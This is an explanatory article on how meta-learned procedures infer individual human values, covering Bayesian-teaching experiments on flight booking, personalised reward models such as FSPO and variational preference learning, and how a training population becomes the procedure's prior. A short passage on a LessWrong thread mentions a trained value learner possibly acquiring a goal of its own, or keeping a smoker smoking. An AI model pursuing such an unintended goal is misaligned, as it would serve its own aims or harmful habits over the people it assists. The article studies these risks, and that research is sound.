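# When a learned method for inferring human values fails on real people

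## Background on learning to infer what a person wants

A value-inference procedure takes evidence about a person, such as choices, ratings or words, and estimates what that person wants. Such procedures matter to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, because a system that serves millions of people cannot have a complete description of each one and must infer what a new person wants from very little evidence. Designers can write a procedure by hand, or they can train a system on many real or simulated people until it can infer what a new person wants from a few examples. Researchers call the second approach meta-learning, or learning to learn. Its main uncertainty is whether a procedure learned on one group of people still works on people outside that group.

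### Five choices and a sixth

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) studied a small version of the problem. A language model played a flight-booking assistant, and a program simulating a person played the traveller. In each of five rounds, the assistant received three flights, each with a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. It recommended one and learned which flight the traveller had picked. Nobody told it what the traveller cared about. After every round, the researchers scored its predictions on 100 new sets of flights. They adapted the task from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), where the assistant also had the traveller's verbal requests.

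Suppose a traveller can choose a ten-hour flight with two stops for $100, a seven-hour flight with one stop for $370, or a nonstop flight of under four and a half hours for $750. If the traveller takes the nonstop, they may hate long flights or hate changing planes. That choice alone doesn't show which, but a later choice between flights that differ in only one feature could.

To write a procedure for this by hand, a designer needs a list of everything a traveller could want and a guess at how common each possibility is. The designer also needs a choice model, an assumption about how a person's choices follow from what the person wants, mistakes included. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, state the flight version compactly. A flight is a list of four numbers, o. The traveller's wants are four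 weights, θ, each of them −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The flight's utility to that traveller is the weighted sum

U(o, θ) = o₁θ₁ + o₂θ₂ + o₃θ₃ + o₄θ₄

and Bayes' rule turns every new choice into a revised belief about the weights:

P(θ | all choices so far) ∝ P(latest choice | flights on offer, θ) × P(θ | earlier choices).

Five possible weights on each of four features make 625 combinations. Qiu and colleagues used 624 simulated travellers, presumably leaving out the one with zero weight on every feature.

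A simpler example has only two kinds of traveller, thrifty and hurried, assumed to be equally common at the outset. The designer assumes that a thrifty traveller takes the cheapest flight 90% of the time and a hurried one 20% of the time. A stranger takes the cheapest flight in four rounds out of five. The probability of that sequence is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.066, if the stranger is thrifty, and 0.2⁴ × 0.8, or about 0.0013, if the stranger is hurried. The stranger is therefore thrifty with a probability of about 98%, and will take the cheapest flight in the sixth round with a probability of about 89%. These results depend heavily on the assumed error rates. If the designer had assumed that thrifty travellers always take the cheapest flight and hurried ones never do, the stranger's mixed record would have had zero probability under both hypotheses, and Bayes' rule could not have been applied.

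The Bayesian Assistant, a program hand-written by Qiu and colleagues, predicted 58% of the simulated travellers' choices after one round and 81% after five. Guessing would score 33%. Gemma 2 9B, an openly available language model, scored 37% after one round and still 37% after five. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a summary of the same work, notes that language models without specific training often assume everyone wants the cheapest option.

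The hand-written Bayesian Assistant does well on the flight task because Qiu and colleagues could list every possible traveller. They didn't build one for their web-shopping task, which uses real product descriptions, because shoppers might want too many different things to list. This is the main argument for learning the procedure. Trained on conversations between simulated travellers and the Bayesian Assistant, the same Gemma model reached 76% on flights after five rounds and could also take on the shopping task.

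Learning the inference procedure from data makes its assumptions harder to see. In the hand-written approach that *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* describes, psychologists state the person's goal and environment, derive the best possible solution, compare it with data, and revise the assumptions if they fail. A critic can object to any of these steps. A learned procedure also has something like a list of possible kinds of people and a guess at how common each is, but it gets both from its training population, the people it practised on. According to *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a Bayesian predictor adapts fastest, on average, to tasks drawn from a given distribution, so training a network to adapt fast pushes it towards the Bayesian predictor for its own training distribution. This theoretical argument does not cover people drawn from a different distribution.

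### Adapting to one person, training across many

Meta-learning nests one learning process inside another. The inner loop adapts the system to a single person, while the outer loop runs across many people and changes the system so that the inner loop works better on the next person. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats each user as a separate learning task and splits that user's data in two. The system adapts to the examples in the support set, and the trainers then score it on the query set, which contains held-back examples from the same user.

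For the traveller, the first five choices are the support set and the sixth is the query set. The system adapts to the five and predicts the sixth, and the outer loop uses the error to adjust the starting point for everybody. Adapting may mean making a few small changes to the system's parameters, as in Cai and colleagues' method, or just reading the five choices as text. The sixth choice is kept separate because a system scored on the five it adapted to could score perfectly by memorizing them.

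Once the system is in use, only the inner loop runs. A new member of the deployment population (the people the finished system serves) supplies a support set and gets back an estimate, but there are no held-out answers to check it against. This is tolerable for flights because the traveller's next booking will expose a bad estimate, but there may be no equivalent check for values.

### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

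For language models the evidence usually consists of comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model, which scores answers by how much a person, or people in general, would prefer them. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The link between scores and comparisons is nearly always the Bradley–Terry formula:

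P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are the two answers, and r is the reward. The chance that a person prefers y to y′ is the logistic function σ of the difference in reward, r(x, y) − r(x, y′). Equal rewards give 50%. If y's reward is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Developers fit r to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible, which means minimizing the sum of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all pairs, where y⁺ is the answer the person chose and y⁻ is the one they rejected.

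The formula is itself a choice model that allows for mistakes and makes them most likely when two answers are close in reward. But it cannot distinguish a careless person with strong preferences from an attentive person with weak ones, because both choose each answer close to half the time, which the formula interprets as a small difference in reward. Tsvilodub and colleagues use the softmax, which extends the formula to three or more options, with a separate parameter for how strongly choices depend on utility. Comparisons alone are not enough to determine how much of a person's consistency to attribute to that parameter and how much to the rewards.

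The basic formula also has no term for who is choosing. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) argue against this omission with a simple example. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, a system that always gives the majority's answer leaves 49% of people unhappy every time, and a system that mixes the answers in proportion leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. A reward model that adapts to the individual could, in principle, please nearly all of them.

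### Choices, tastes and values

In this literature, "preference" covers at least three things. A choice is an event, such as taking a nonstop flight or marking one answer as better than another. A taste is a lasting disposition behind such events, like a liking for short flights or blunt answers. A value is something the person would endorse on reflection as worth caring about. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values more tightly as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental".

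A choice model estimates a person's tastes from the choices recorded in training data. That estimate is enough for booking flights, but inferring the person's values takes a further step, which the data do not supply. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that a person who puts career before relationships leaves the same record whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. The data also record choices driven by addiction or passing fads in the same way.

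Working with choices still has practical advantages. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) grants that a machine can access the preferences people reveal through behaviour and that welfare economists know a good deal about handling them, but it also notes that people choose badly for many reasons. Some economists therefore discard choices made under conditions such as addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that somebody must first decide which conditions distort a choice, and that a ranking of options can't settle this. They seem right that the judgement has to come from somewhere else. With a learned procedure, it comes largely from whoever builds the training population and decides what counts as the correct answer for each person in it.

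In practice most researchers skip the step. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls approaches that define values in terms of preferences "preferentist". In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 79% neither defined nor described values. Their sample probably tilted towards preferences, because they drew it from highly cited papers that cite four well-known works on training from human feedback. The readers also agreed less often on whether a paper defined values (75% of the time) than on whether it relied on preferences (86%). Even allowing for these limitations, the use of preferences in place of values is widespread.

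Some recorded choices may not reflect any preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or made up a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. An annotator who picks answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning, but an annotator with no view produces data that look much the same. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from existing feedback data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Pure noise would tend to cancel out, but the inconsistent annotators leaned in a particular direction, so removing them also changes whose views count. The problem is probably mild where one answer is plainly better, and worst for contested moral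 questions.

### From simulated agents to people

An exchange on LessWrong, an online forum much used by alignment researchers, raised the idea of learning a general method for inferring values. In the post *Alignment and Deep Learning*, a writer called Aiyen drew an analogy with the board game Go. Nobody could write down what makes a good Go move, yet a trained network learned to beat the best players. Human values are similarly hard to define, so Aiyen proposed training agents in virtual environments to predict one another's goals. Each agent's actions would be scored by the other agent's original values, so that it would gain nothing by altering those values. Aiyen conceded that morality, unlike Go, is not easy to score. The virtual environment avoids this problem because its designers know what goal they gave each agent.

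One reader answered that Aiyen in effect wanted to "meta-learn value learning", and that the resulting learner "might not generalize to the human-value-learning case". Aiyen hoped that practice on a wide enough variety of agents would carry over to humans. Another comment supported this hope by citing a robot hand that OpenAI trained in simulations with varied physics and then ran successfully in the real world. The comparison is limited because engineers know roughly what range of friction and weight a real hand will meet, while nobody has a comparable range for human minds.

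A commenter in the same thread argued that if the training agents mostly do what they want, the system will conclude that a smoker who wants to quit really wants to go on smoking while complaining about it. Aiyen replied that a human psychologist might conclude the same, and suggested treating the smoker as wanting both relief from craving and freedom from the harms of smoking. A capable system could then try to serve both wants, though Aiyen admitted that a weaker one might just keep the smoker smoking. Other commenters worried that the trained system might acquire a goal of its own, which is a separate danger from misreading someone else's.

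"Might not generalize" can mean several things, and a procedure can pass a test of one and fail a test of another.

- **New people.** Barreto and colleagues separate predicting new answers from people in the training data, which they call intra-user generalization, from predicting people who were never in it, which they call inter-user generalization. Cai and colleagues' "unseen users" belong to the inter-user case: they take no part in training but supply a few examples when they arrive.
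- **New tasks.** In meta-learning "task" usually means one person, but here it means a different kind of decision. Gemma trained only on flights rose from 37% to 66% on choosing hotels and from 54% to 73% on web shopping, in Qiu and colleagues' tests, though training directly on shopping did better still. All of these decisions concern tastes. Carrying a procedure over from flights to moral commitments would be a much longer jump.
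- **Real people in place of simulated ones.** A simulated traveller has wants that a programmer wrote down, and chooses in line with them every time. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 human participants to state their preferences and then choose flights, and the choices did not always match the statements. Every assistant they tested after training, and the hand-written one too, predicted these people less accurately than it had predicted the simulated travellers.

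## How value-inference procedures are trained

The outer loop uses the parameters of a neural network to store what people in general tend to want. The inner loop's estimate of what one person wants can be a few numerical weights, an unlabelled vector, a prompt or a written description, depending on the design. The form designers choose largely determines how much a new person has to tell the system, and whether anyone can check what the system has concluded.

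### Predecessors in simulated worlds

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes a network, the ToMnet, trained to predict what simulated agents would do next as they moved around a grid. One part of the network condensed an agent's past episodes into a short vector, and another part used that vector to predict the agent's behaviour on a new grid. Earlier methods had started from a hand-written model of agents as planners who make some mistakes, but the ToMnet had to learn regularities from the agents it was trained on. In the simplest test, every agent had fixed probabilities of moving in each direction or standing still. After training on 1,000 agents of one "species", the network came close to ideal Bayesian inference on new members of that species. It did worse on other species because it still applied the prior it had learned from the first. When trained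 on a mixture of two species, it learned a prior that covered both.

In a later test, each agent had its own preferences among four objects, but a fifth of the agents also disliked walking so much that they mostly took whatever was nearest. The network predicted that an agent that crossed the grid for a distant object would do so again, but its predictions were less certain after an agent took the nearest object, since the agent might have liked the object or might just have disliked walking. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends the design to teams, using a single network to model several kinds of teammate.

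A second line of work began with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations of a task and normally needs many of them. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reduced the number by learning a starting point that can be turned into a suitable reward function for a new task with a few small adjustments. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) inferred a hidden variable from one demonstration and fed it to a reward function shared by all tasks. Its explicit choice model, called maximum entropy, assumes that the probability of a course of action grows exponentially with its total reward. When there are only two options and nothing else affects the choice, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula. Because the shared reward function could end up not depending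 on the hidden variable, Yu and colleagues added a training term to keep the two connected. The learned starting point and the inferred variable both reappear in methods for language models.

### Learned starting points

Meta Reward Modeling, the method of Cai and colleagues, gives person i a reward that is a weighted sum of K base functions:

r_i(x, y) = w_i1 φ₁(x, y) + … + w_iK φ_K(x, y)

Everyone shares the base functions φ, which take as input the numerical summaries of text (embeddings) that an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward, produces. Only the weights differ between people. The inner loop starts from shared weights w₀ and moves them a small step to make the person's own comparisons more probable:

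w_i = w₀ − α ∇L(w₀; support set of person i)

Here L is the Bradley–Terry loss and α is the size of the step. For a single comparison the formula becomes easier to interpret. Let d be the list of differences between the base scores of the chosen answer and those of the rejected one, and let p be the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. Then

w_i = w₀ + α (1 − p) d

so the weights move towards whatever the chosen answer had more of, and they move further when the choice was a surprise. Suppose that w₀ is (1, 1) and that the chosen answer scores 1 higher on the first base function and 2 lower on the second. The difference in reward is −1, which gives the choice a probability of only 27%. A step with α = 0.5 changes the weights to about (1.37, 0.27), and the same choice now has a probability of 70%. Cai and colleagues took one step per person, with α at 0.001 or 0.005,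 so a person's weights probably stay much closer to the shared start than in this example.

The outer loop updates the starting point from the losses of the adapted weights on the query sets:

w₀ ← w₀ − β ∇A(query losses of the people in the batch)

with the same update for each φ. The gradient runs back through the inner step. Training therefore favours weights that do well after adaptation, which need not be the weights that suit the average person best as they stand. The function A gives more influence to people whom the model still predicts badly. It multiplies each person's loss L_i by σ((L_i − τ)/γ), where τ is roughly the median loss in the batch and γ is 0.5. A person whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold gets a multiplier of 0.73, and a person 0.5 below it gets 0.27.

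Cai and colleagues tested the method on two sets of real preference data. PRISM contains conversations in which participants chose between model answers, about six conversations for each of 1,287 people. Reddit TLDR contains judgements of summaries by 40 annotators. The researchers trained the system on half of the people in each dataset, then adapted it to each of the others using about three conversations on PRISM or 50 comparisons on Reddit TLDR. For this second group, the best version predicted 65.2% of the held-back choices on PRISM, against 64.2% for a single reward model that treated everyone alike. On Reddit TLDR it predicted 69.6%, against 67.8%. Part of these small gains came from better embeddings, because the best version used a newer release of Skywork-Reward than the single model apparently did. With the older release, the gain on PRISM was 0.7 points.

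The starting point does matter, though. When Cai and colleagues fitted each person's weights without meta-learning, accuracy on unseen PRISM users fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, which is worse than not personalizing at all. With so few comparisons per person, ordinary fitting probably picks up more noise than preference, and a good starting point reduces this problem. Accuracy also varied widely between people. For the tenth of unseen PRISM users whom the method predicted worst, it was 37.9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of this is selection, since the method will predict a few people badly by chance when each supplies only a handful of test comparisons.

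Cai and colleagues score answers with a weighted sum of two base functions. Their main assumption about people is that they differ only in how they weight these two functions. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number never changes which answer scores higher, so the system can learn only one number about how a person ranks answers, the direction in which the pair of weights points. Adding more base functions brought no noticeable gain, perhaps because preferences in these data vary along very few dimensions, or because a few comparisons are not enough to reveal more. The method also assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed, which Cai and colleagues list as a limitation.

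### Shared features, fitted coefficients

Barreto and colleagues use the same kind of weighted sum but train it differently. In their reward-feature model, a network computes d features of each answer, and person h's reward is the inner product of those features with a list of d coefficients:

r_h(x, y) = ⟨φ(x, y), w_h⟩

Each rater has a separate list of coefficients, and gradient descent fits all the lists together with the network that computes the features. Training does not simulate adapting to a new rater, as Meta Reward Modeling does. The features become general because many raters have to share them. If d, the number of features, is too large, raters no longer have to share features, and the model becomes a separate reward model for each rater.

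For a new person, the system keeps the features fixed and fits a new list of coefficients to that person's comparisons by logistic regression. This problem is convex, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a local optimum that is worse than the best solution, but there can be many best solutions. With 32 coefficients and ten comparisons, infinitely many lists will usually fit the comparisons perfectly, and the rule for choosing among them is another assumption about people. In Meta Reward Modeling, the learned starting point serves as this rule.

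To test the model, Barreto and colleagues simulated raters who each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The model received only the raters' choices and had to learn useful features from them. From ten comparisons, it predicted about 70% of the choices of 500 new raters. The researchers also fitted coefficients to the features of an ordinary reward model, trained without telling raters apart, but the result did no better than a model with no adaptation. Features useful for personalization do not seem to appear by themselves when training pools everyone's answers. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose language models from 2024, performed at chance with the same ten comparisons in their prompts, though current models may do better.

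This test suited the model because each simulated rater chose by an exact weighted sum of features, as the model assumes. Real people are harder to predict. Cai and colleagues tested LoRe, a method that Barreto and colleagues describe as having the same architecture. On unseen PRISM users, LoRe reached 63.1%, about a point below the single reward model. On Reddit TLDR, where each new person supplied 50 comparisons, it reached 68.6%, slightly above the single reward model. So the architecture can help real people, but apparently only those who supply a fair number of comparisons.

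The weighted sum also lets designers add hand-made features, such as ones for safety or factual accuracy, and see how much weight each person's estimate puts on them. The learned features have no names, so somebody has to work out afterwards what each one measures.

### A person in the prompt

A language model can also adapt without changing any parameters, by reading a person's past comparisons as text. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, trained a model to do this well. Few-Shot Preference Optimization repeats four steps:

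1. Pick a person from the training population.
2. Draw a few of that person's labelled comparisons and put them in the prompt.
3. Draw other comparisons from the same person and hide the labels.
4. Compute the loss on the hidden labels and update the model's parameters.

The prompt is the support set, and the hidden comparisons are the query set. In symbols, training minimizes

E over people i, E over comparisons from i [ L(x, y⁺, y⁻ | N other comparisons from i) ]

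where y⁺ is the answer that the person preferred. For the loss itself, Singh and colleagues got their best results with a formula called IPO:

L = (h − 1/(2β))²

h = log[π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − log[π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under a reference copy from before this training. The prompt always includes the person's comparisons. The quantity h measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the preferred answer. The loss is zero when h reaches the target 1/(2β), so shifting the odds further cannot lower the loss. The shift in the model's own probabilities replaces a separate reward model, and the trained model writes personalized answers directly.

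The method's assumptions about people come almost entirely from its training population. It has no explicit list of possible people and no weighted sum. The training population consisted of synthetic people played by language models, although Singh and colleagues later tried the system on real people. N two-way comparisons in the prompt can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of person, so eight comparisons can distinguish at most 256. Telling apart the 1,500 synthetic people in the largest test would take at least 11 comparisons, even if every one were perfectly informative.

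In an optional step, the model makes its estimate visible by writing a short description of the person from the comparisons before it answers. It then uses both the comparisons and the description to write its answer. To train this step, Singh and colleagues had the model write several descriptions and rewarded the ones closest in meaning to the true one. A true description exists only because the people are synthetic, so anyone training this step on real people would first have to decide what counts as a correct description of them.

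In the largest test, a language model judged each system's answers against those of an unpersonalized Llama 3.2 3B. It preferred FSPO's answers 82.6% of the time, or 90.3% with the written description. Giving Llama the true description, with no inference, produced 90.9%. These figures overstate what personalization contributed, because IPO training alone, apparently without any comparisons in the prompt, reached 72.4%. Much of the improvement therefore came from training on this kind of answer. The further rises to 82.6% and 90.3% are better evidence that the model had learned something about individuals.

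*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) also puts the estimate into words. It reasons over a person's earlier choices to write a persona, which then guides a language model's judgements. In Cai and colleagues' tests on unseen PRISM users, a fine-tuned version reached 64.5%, roughly level with the single reward model. A readable persona is easier to challenge than a list of weights, but it may not fully explain the output. FSPO in particular still has the raw comparisons in its prompt, so it can respond to patterns that the description leaves out.

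### A hidden variable for each person

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced variational preference learning, which represents a person as a vector z that is not directly observed. An encoder network takes the person's comparisons and returns a probability distribution over z, with a mean and a variance for each dimension. A decoder network takes an answer and a value of z and returns a reward r(x, y, z). The Bradley–Terry formula then applies as usual, with r(x, y, z) in place of r(x, y).

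Training maximizes

E[log P(the person's choices | z)] − β KL(q(z | the person's comparisons) ‖ p(z))

where the expectation E runs over people and over values of z from the encoder's distribution q. The first term rewards vectors that help to predict the person's choices. The second is a penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the encoder's distribution has moved from a fixed prior p(z), a standard bell curve centred on zero in every dimension. The encoder may depart from the prior only where the gain in prediction is worth the cost. A person who supplies few or ambiguous comparisons therefore gets an estimate close to the middle of the population.

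The system runs the encoder once for each new person. A language model first turns each prompt and answer into an embedding, and a small network combines the two embeddings in each comparison. An attention layer then merges the comparisons into one distribution over z. Poddar and colleagues compare this to a short survey of two to eight questions. Because the encoder returns a distribution, the system can choose the questions that would most reduce its uncertainty. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way gave the same performance with half as many questions.

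The choice model depends only on differences in reward, so rewards of 100 and 50 fit a comparison exactly as well as rewards of 50 and 0. Poddar and colleagues found that the scale of the rewards varied widely between values of z, the latent variable that represents a person's preferences, which made it hard to train one system to serve everyone. They replaced each raw reward with the average probability that the person would prefer that answer to the alternatives. This puts everyone on a scale from 0 to 1, but it still can't distinguish careless choices from weak preferences.

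Poddar and colleagues tested the method on language using UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored answers for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They simulated two types of user, one who always preferred the more helpful answer and one who always preferred the more honest answer, and removed the pairs on which the two agreed. A model built on GPT-2 predicted 74.8% of choices correctly, against 49.8% for a single reward model. This test favors the method, because a model that can't tell the two types apart can do little better than guess on such pairs, while one well-understood choice is enough to identify the type. With four types, the gap shrank from 25 percentage points to 8 (61.5% against 53.5%).

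Later tests were less favourable. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained the method on newer models and found that with four types the decoder made no use of z, a danger Yu and colleagues had anticipated in 2019. Accuracy was then about the same as a single reward model's. Cai and colleagues also found no advantage for unseen people on PRISM (64.0% against 64.2%). Variational preference learning can work when there are a few sharply different kinds of people, but there is little sign so far that it captures the finer differences between real people.

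### Imitating a Bayesian reasoner

The designs described so far learn to infer values by trying to predict choices. Qiu and colleagues' flight assistant instead learned by copying a hand-written Bayesian program. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) went further by training a language model to copy both the questions a Bayesian program chose and the belief behind each one.

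One of their three tasks is to recommend films. A simulated user has eight hidden weights, one for each attribute of a film, and likes a film in proportion to the weighted sum of its attributes. The system may ask ten questions, each about which of two already seen films the user prefers, and then recommends one of 40 unseen films. The teacher is a small program that keeps a belief q about the weights θ. After each answer it chooses the new belief that maximizes

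E_q[log P(answer | θ, question)] − KL(q ‖ previous belief)

This resembles the objective of variational preference learning, except that the previous belief replaces the fixed prior. The new belief should fit the latest answer while staying close to what earlier answers supported. If the teacher could represent every possible belief, optimizing this objective would be equivalent to applying Bayes' rule. To reduce computation, the teacher treats the eight weights as independent. This loses information because an answer often shows that one of two weights must be high without showing which.

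To choose its next question, the teacher calculates the expected information gain:

gain = H[answer] − E_q H[answer | θ]

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the overall uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the weights were known, because people sometimes choose against their own preferences. The earlier example of thrifty and hurried travellers shows the formula at work. At first the two types are equally likely, and asking a traveller to choose between a cheap flight and a fast one is worth about 0.40 bits. After four cheap choices in five, the traveller is thrifty with a probability of 98%, and the same question is worth only about 0.04 bits. A good questioner would move on to something else.

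Li and colleagues ran the teacher on thousands of synthetic episodes and trained Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce its transcripts. In one version, the transcripts contained only questions and recommendations. In the other, the model also had to write out the teacher's current estimate of the eight weights at each turn and a score for every candidate film before recommending one. The model trained to write the estimates and scores found the user's favourite unseen film in 34.5% of episodes, compared with 8.5% for the model trained without them. The teacher found it in 41.0% and the untrained model in 3.2%.

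To find out why, Li and colleagues gave the first version the teacher's questions and answers and asked only for a recommendation, which hardly helped. When they applied ideal Bayesian inference to the model's own questions, success rose much of the way to the teacher's level. The model had mostly learned to ask useful questions, but it couldn't turn the answers into a conclusion without writing out the intermediate steps.

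The written belief is unusually easy to read because it lists eight named weights. Li and colleagues found that the recommendation was almost always the film with the highest written score, so the text seems to determine the decision. But the model writes only its best guess for each weight, without a confidence level. A reader therefore can't distinguish a well-supported estimate from one based on a single answer, and the system has no signal to prompt it to correct a mistaken belief.

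The weakness of imitation is that the student also copies the teacher's assumptions. The assumptions here are that eight attributes are enough, that the weights simply add up, and that every combination of weights is equally likely at the start. The simulated users fit all of these assumptions and always answer consistently. The training also generalized poorly. The other two tasks were decoding logic circuits and guessing words, and models trained on two of the three tasks did about as well on the third as the untrained model. Qiu and colleagues did find transfer from flights to hotels and shopping, perhaps because those tasks are much more alike.

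### The designs side by side

The amounts of evidence in the table are those that researchers used in their tests. They are not minimum requirements.

| Design | Evidence from a new person | What adapts | Can a reader interpret the estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Reward Modeling | About three conversations (PRISM) or 50 comparisons (Reddit TLDR) | Two weights, by one small step from a learned start | Partly: the weights are visible, but the base functions have no names |
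| Reward-feature model | 10 to 50 comparisons | One coefficient per feature, often 32, by logistic regression | Partly: hand-made features are clear, learned ones need interpreting |
| FSPO | Four or eight comparisons in the film-review tests | Only the text in the prompt | Yes, if the model writes a description, though the description may leave things out |
| Variational preference learning | Two to eight comparisons | A distribution over a hidden vector, from one run of the encoder | No, except by seeing which people have similar vectors |
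| Distilled Bayesian reasoner | Ten answers to questions that the system chooses | A written belief, revised after every answer | Yes: eight named weights, but without any measure of confidence |

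## What a trained procedure assumes about people

The model that Li and colleagues trained got its assumptions from a hand-written teacher program. Procedures without a teacher get theirs from the training population. For many of these procedures, a short proof shows that the make-up of the population acts as the prior and its members' habits act as the choice model.

### How average loss leads to Bayes' rule

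Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, set out the proof for systems that adapt by reading evidence while their parameters stay fixed. Their training loop translates easily to people. Draw a person of type θ from the training population and record a sequence τ of that person's choices. Penalize the system by −log π(τ), where π(τ) is the probability it gave to that sequence. Then repeat this over many people and adjust the parameters to reduce the average penalty:

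average loss = −Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_τ P(τ | θ) log π(τ)

P(θ) is how often training draws a person of type θ, and P(τ | θ) is how often such a person produces the sequence τ. The system never sees θ, so π(τ) is the same whoever made the choices, and one can sum over people first. Writing P(τ) for Σ_θ P(θ) P(τ | θ), the loss becomes

average loss = −Σ_τ P(τ) log π(τ)

This is smallest when π(τ) = P(τ) for every sequence. Splitting the sequence into one prediction after another gives

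π(next choice | earlier choices) = Σ_θ P(θ | earlier choices) × P(next choice | θ, earlier choices)

which is exactly what Bayes' rule prescribes. Nobody has to program it. P(θ) is simply the share of each type in the training population, and P(next choice | θ, …) is how often people of that type made that choice in training, slips included.

A trained network's predictions can depend heavily on the population it was trained on. Ortega and colleagues trained a small network to predict tosses of coins whose bias was equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. After n heads in t tosses, the Bayesian probability that the next toss is heads is (n + 1)/(t + 2), which gives 80% after three heads in a row. If nearly all the training coins had been fair, the prediction after the same three heads would have stayed close to 50%.

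The proof covers some of the designs for language models more fully than others. It requires a logarithmic loss, such as the Bradley–Terry loss. FSPO uses a squared loss, but this makes little difference. If p is the Bayesian probability that a person prefers answer y, the average loss is smallest when the shift towards y is (2p − 1)/(2β), so in an ideally trained model the shift still increases with p. Meta Reward Modeling adapts by one small step on two weights, which limits how close it can get to the Bayesian prediction.

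In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested whether real networks reach the minimum, using 14 tasks for which they could compute the exact Bayesian solution. Ten were prediction tasks, such as guessing the next toss of a coin, and four involved choosing repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. They trained ten networks on each task, and the networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from the exact solution. They also compared the internal workings of the networks and the Bayesian program by learning a map from the memory states of each to those of the other. The Bayesian program reproduced the networks' outputs well, but the networks did not always reproduce the program's, probably because they stored details that a Bayesian program can discard, such as the order of heads and tails. Mikulik and colleagues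 note that the match depends on the network being able to represent the solution and on training finding it, which may not happen on harder tasks.

Later work found the match on harder sequences too. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* describes networks trained on streams whose source changed at unannounced moments. Their performance came very close to that of the exact algorithm for such streams. When the changes followed a different pattern, both the networks and the exact algorithm for their training data did worse. The networks had learned to adapt, but they had also inherited the training population's regularities as a prior.

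For large language models, the Bayesian reading is only an approximation. The same review cites experiments in which leading models systematically violated a condition that every Bayesian predictor satisfies when the order of the data carries no information. The proof also does not cover evidence that could not have occurred in training. When networks trained on sequences of 256 steps were tested on 1,024, an older recurrent design got gradually worse, while transformers, the design behind current language models, failed badly. The exact algorithm still worked on the longer sequences. Outside its training data, a network can do worse than the Bayesian ideal or, in some experiments, better. The ideal is still a useful guide to what training pushes a procedure towards, and one can work out the ideal's mistakes by hand.

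### Ten choices by a traveller who dislikes stops

Suppose every menu offers two flights, a cheap one and a fast one. The training population contains two types of traveller. Type A, 80% of the population, takes the cheap flight with probability 0.9. Type B, the other 20%, takes the fast flight with probability 0.9. An ideally trained procedure is then used to infer the values of a real traveller who cares about neither price nor speed and always takes the flight with fewer stops. That flight happens to be the cheap one in seven of the first ten menus and the fast one in the other three.

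Each cheap choice multiplies the odds in favour of type A by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and each fast choice divides them by 9. After ten menus the odds are

(0.8 / 0.2) × 9⁷ / 9³ = 4 × 9⁴ = 26,244 to 1

The procedure puts the probability that the traveller is type A at 99.996%. This is wrong, but the ten choices give little sign of it. A type A traveller would take the cheap flight seven times or fewer in ten about 7% of the time, so the result is unusual but not alarming. The procedure would also do fairly well in a test on held-back choices. It predicts the cheap flight every time, which is right 70% of the time as long as the menus keep the same mix, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. More evidence makes the problem worse, since every further ten menus of this kind multiply the odds of type A by 6,561. If airlines changed their prices after the first ten menus so that the cheap flight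 always had more stops, the procedure would be wrong about the next five choices. It would then switch to type B and predict correctly, but it would still be wrong about what the traveller wants.

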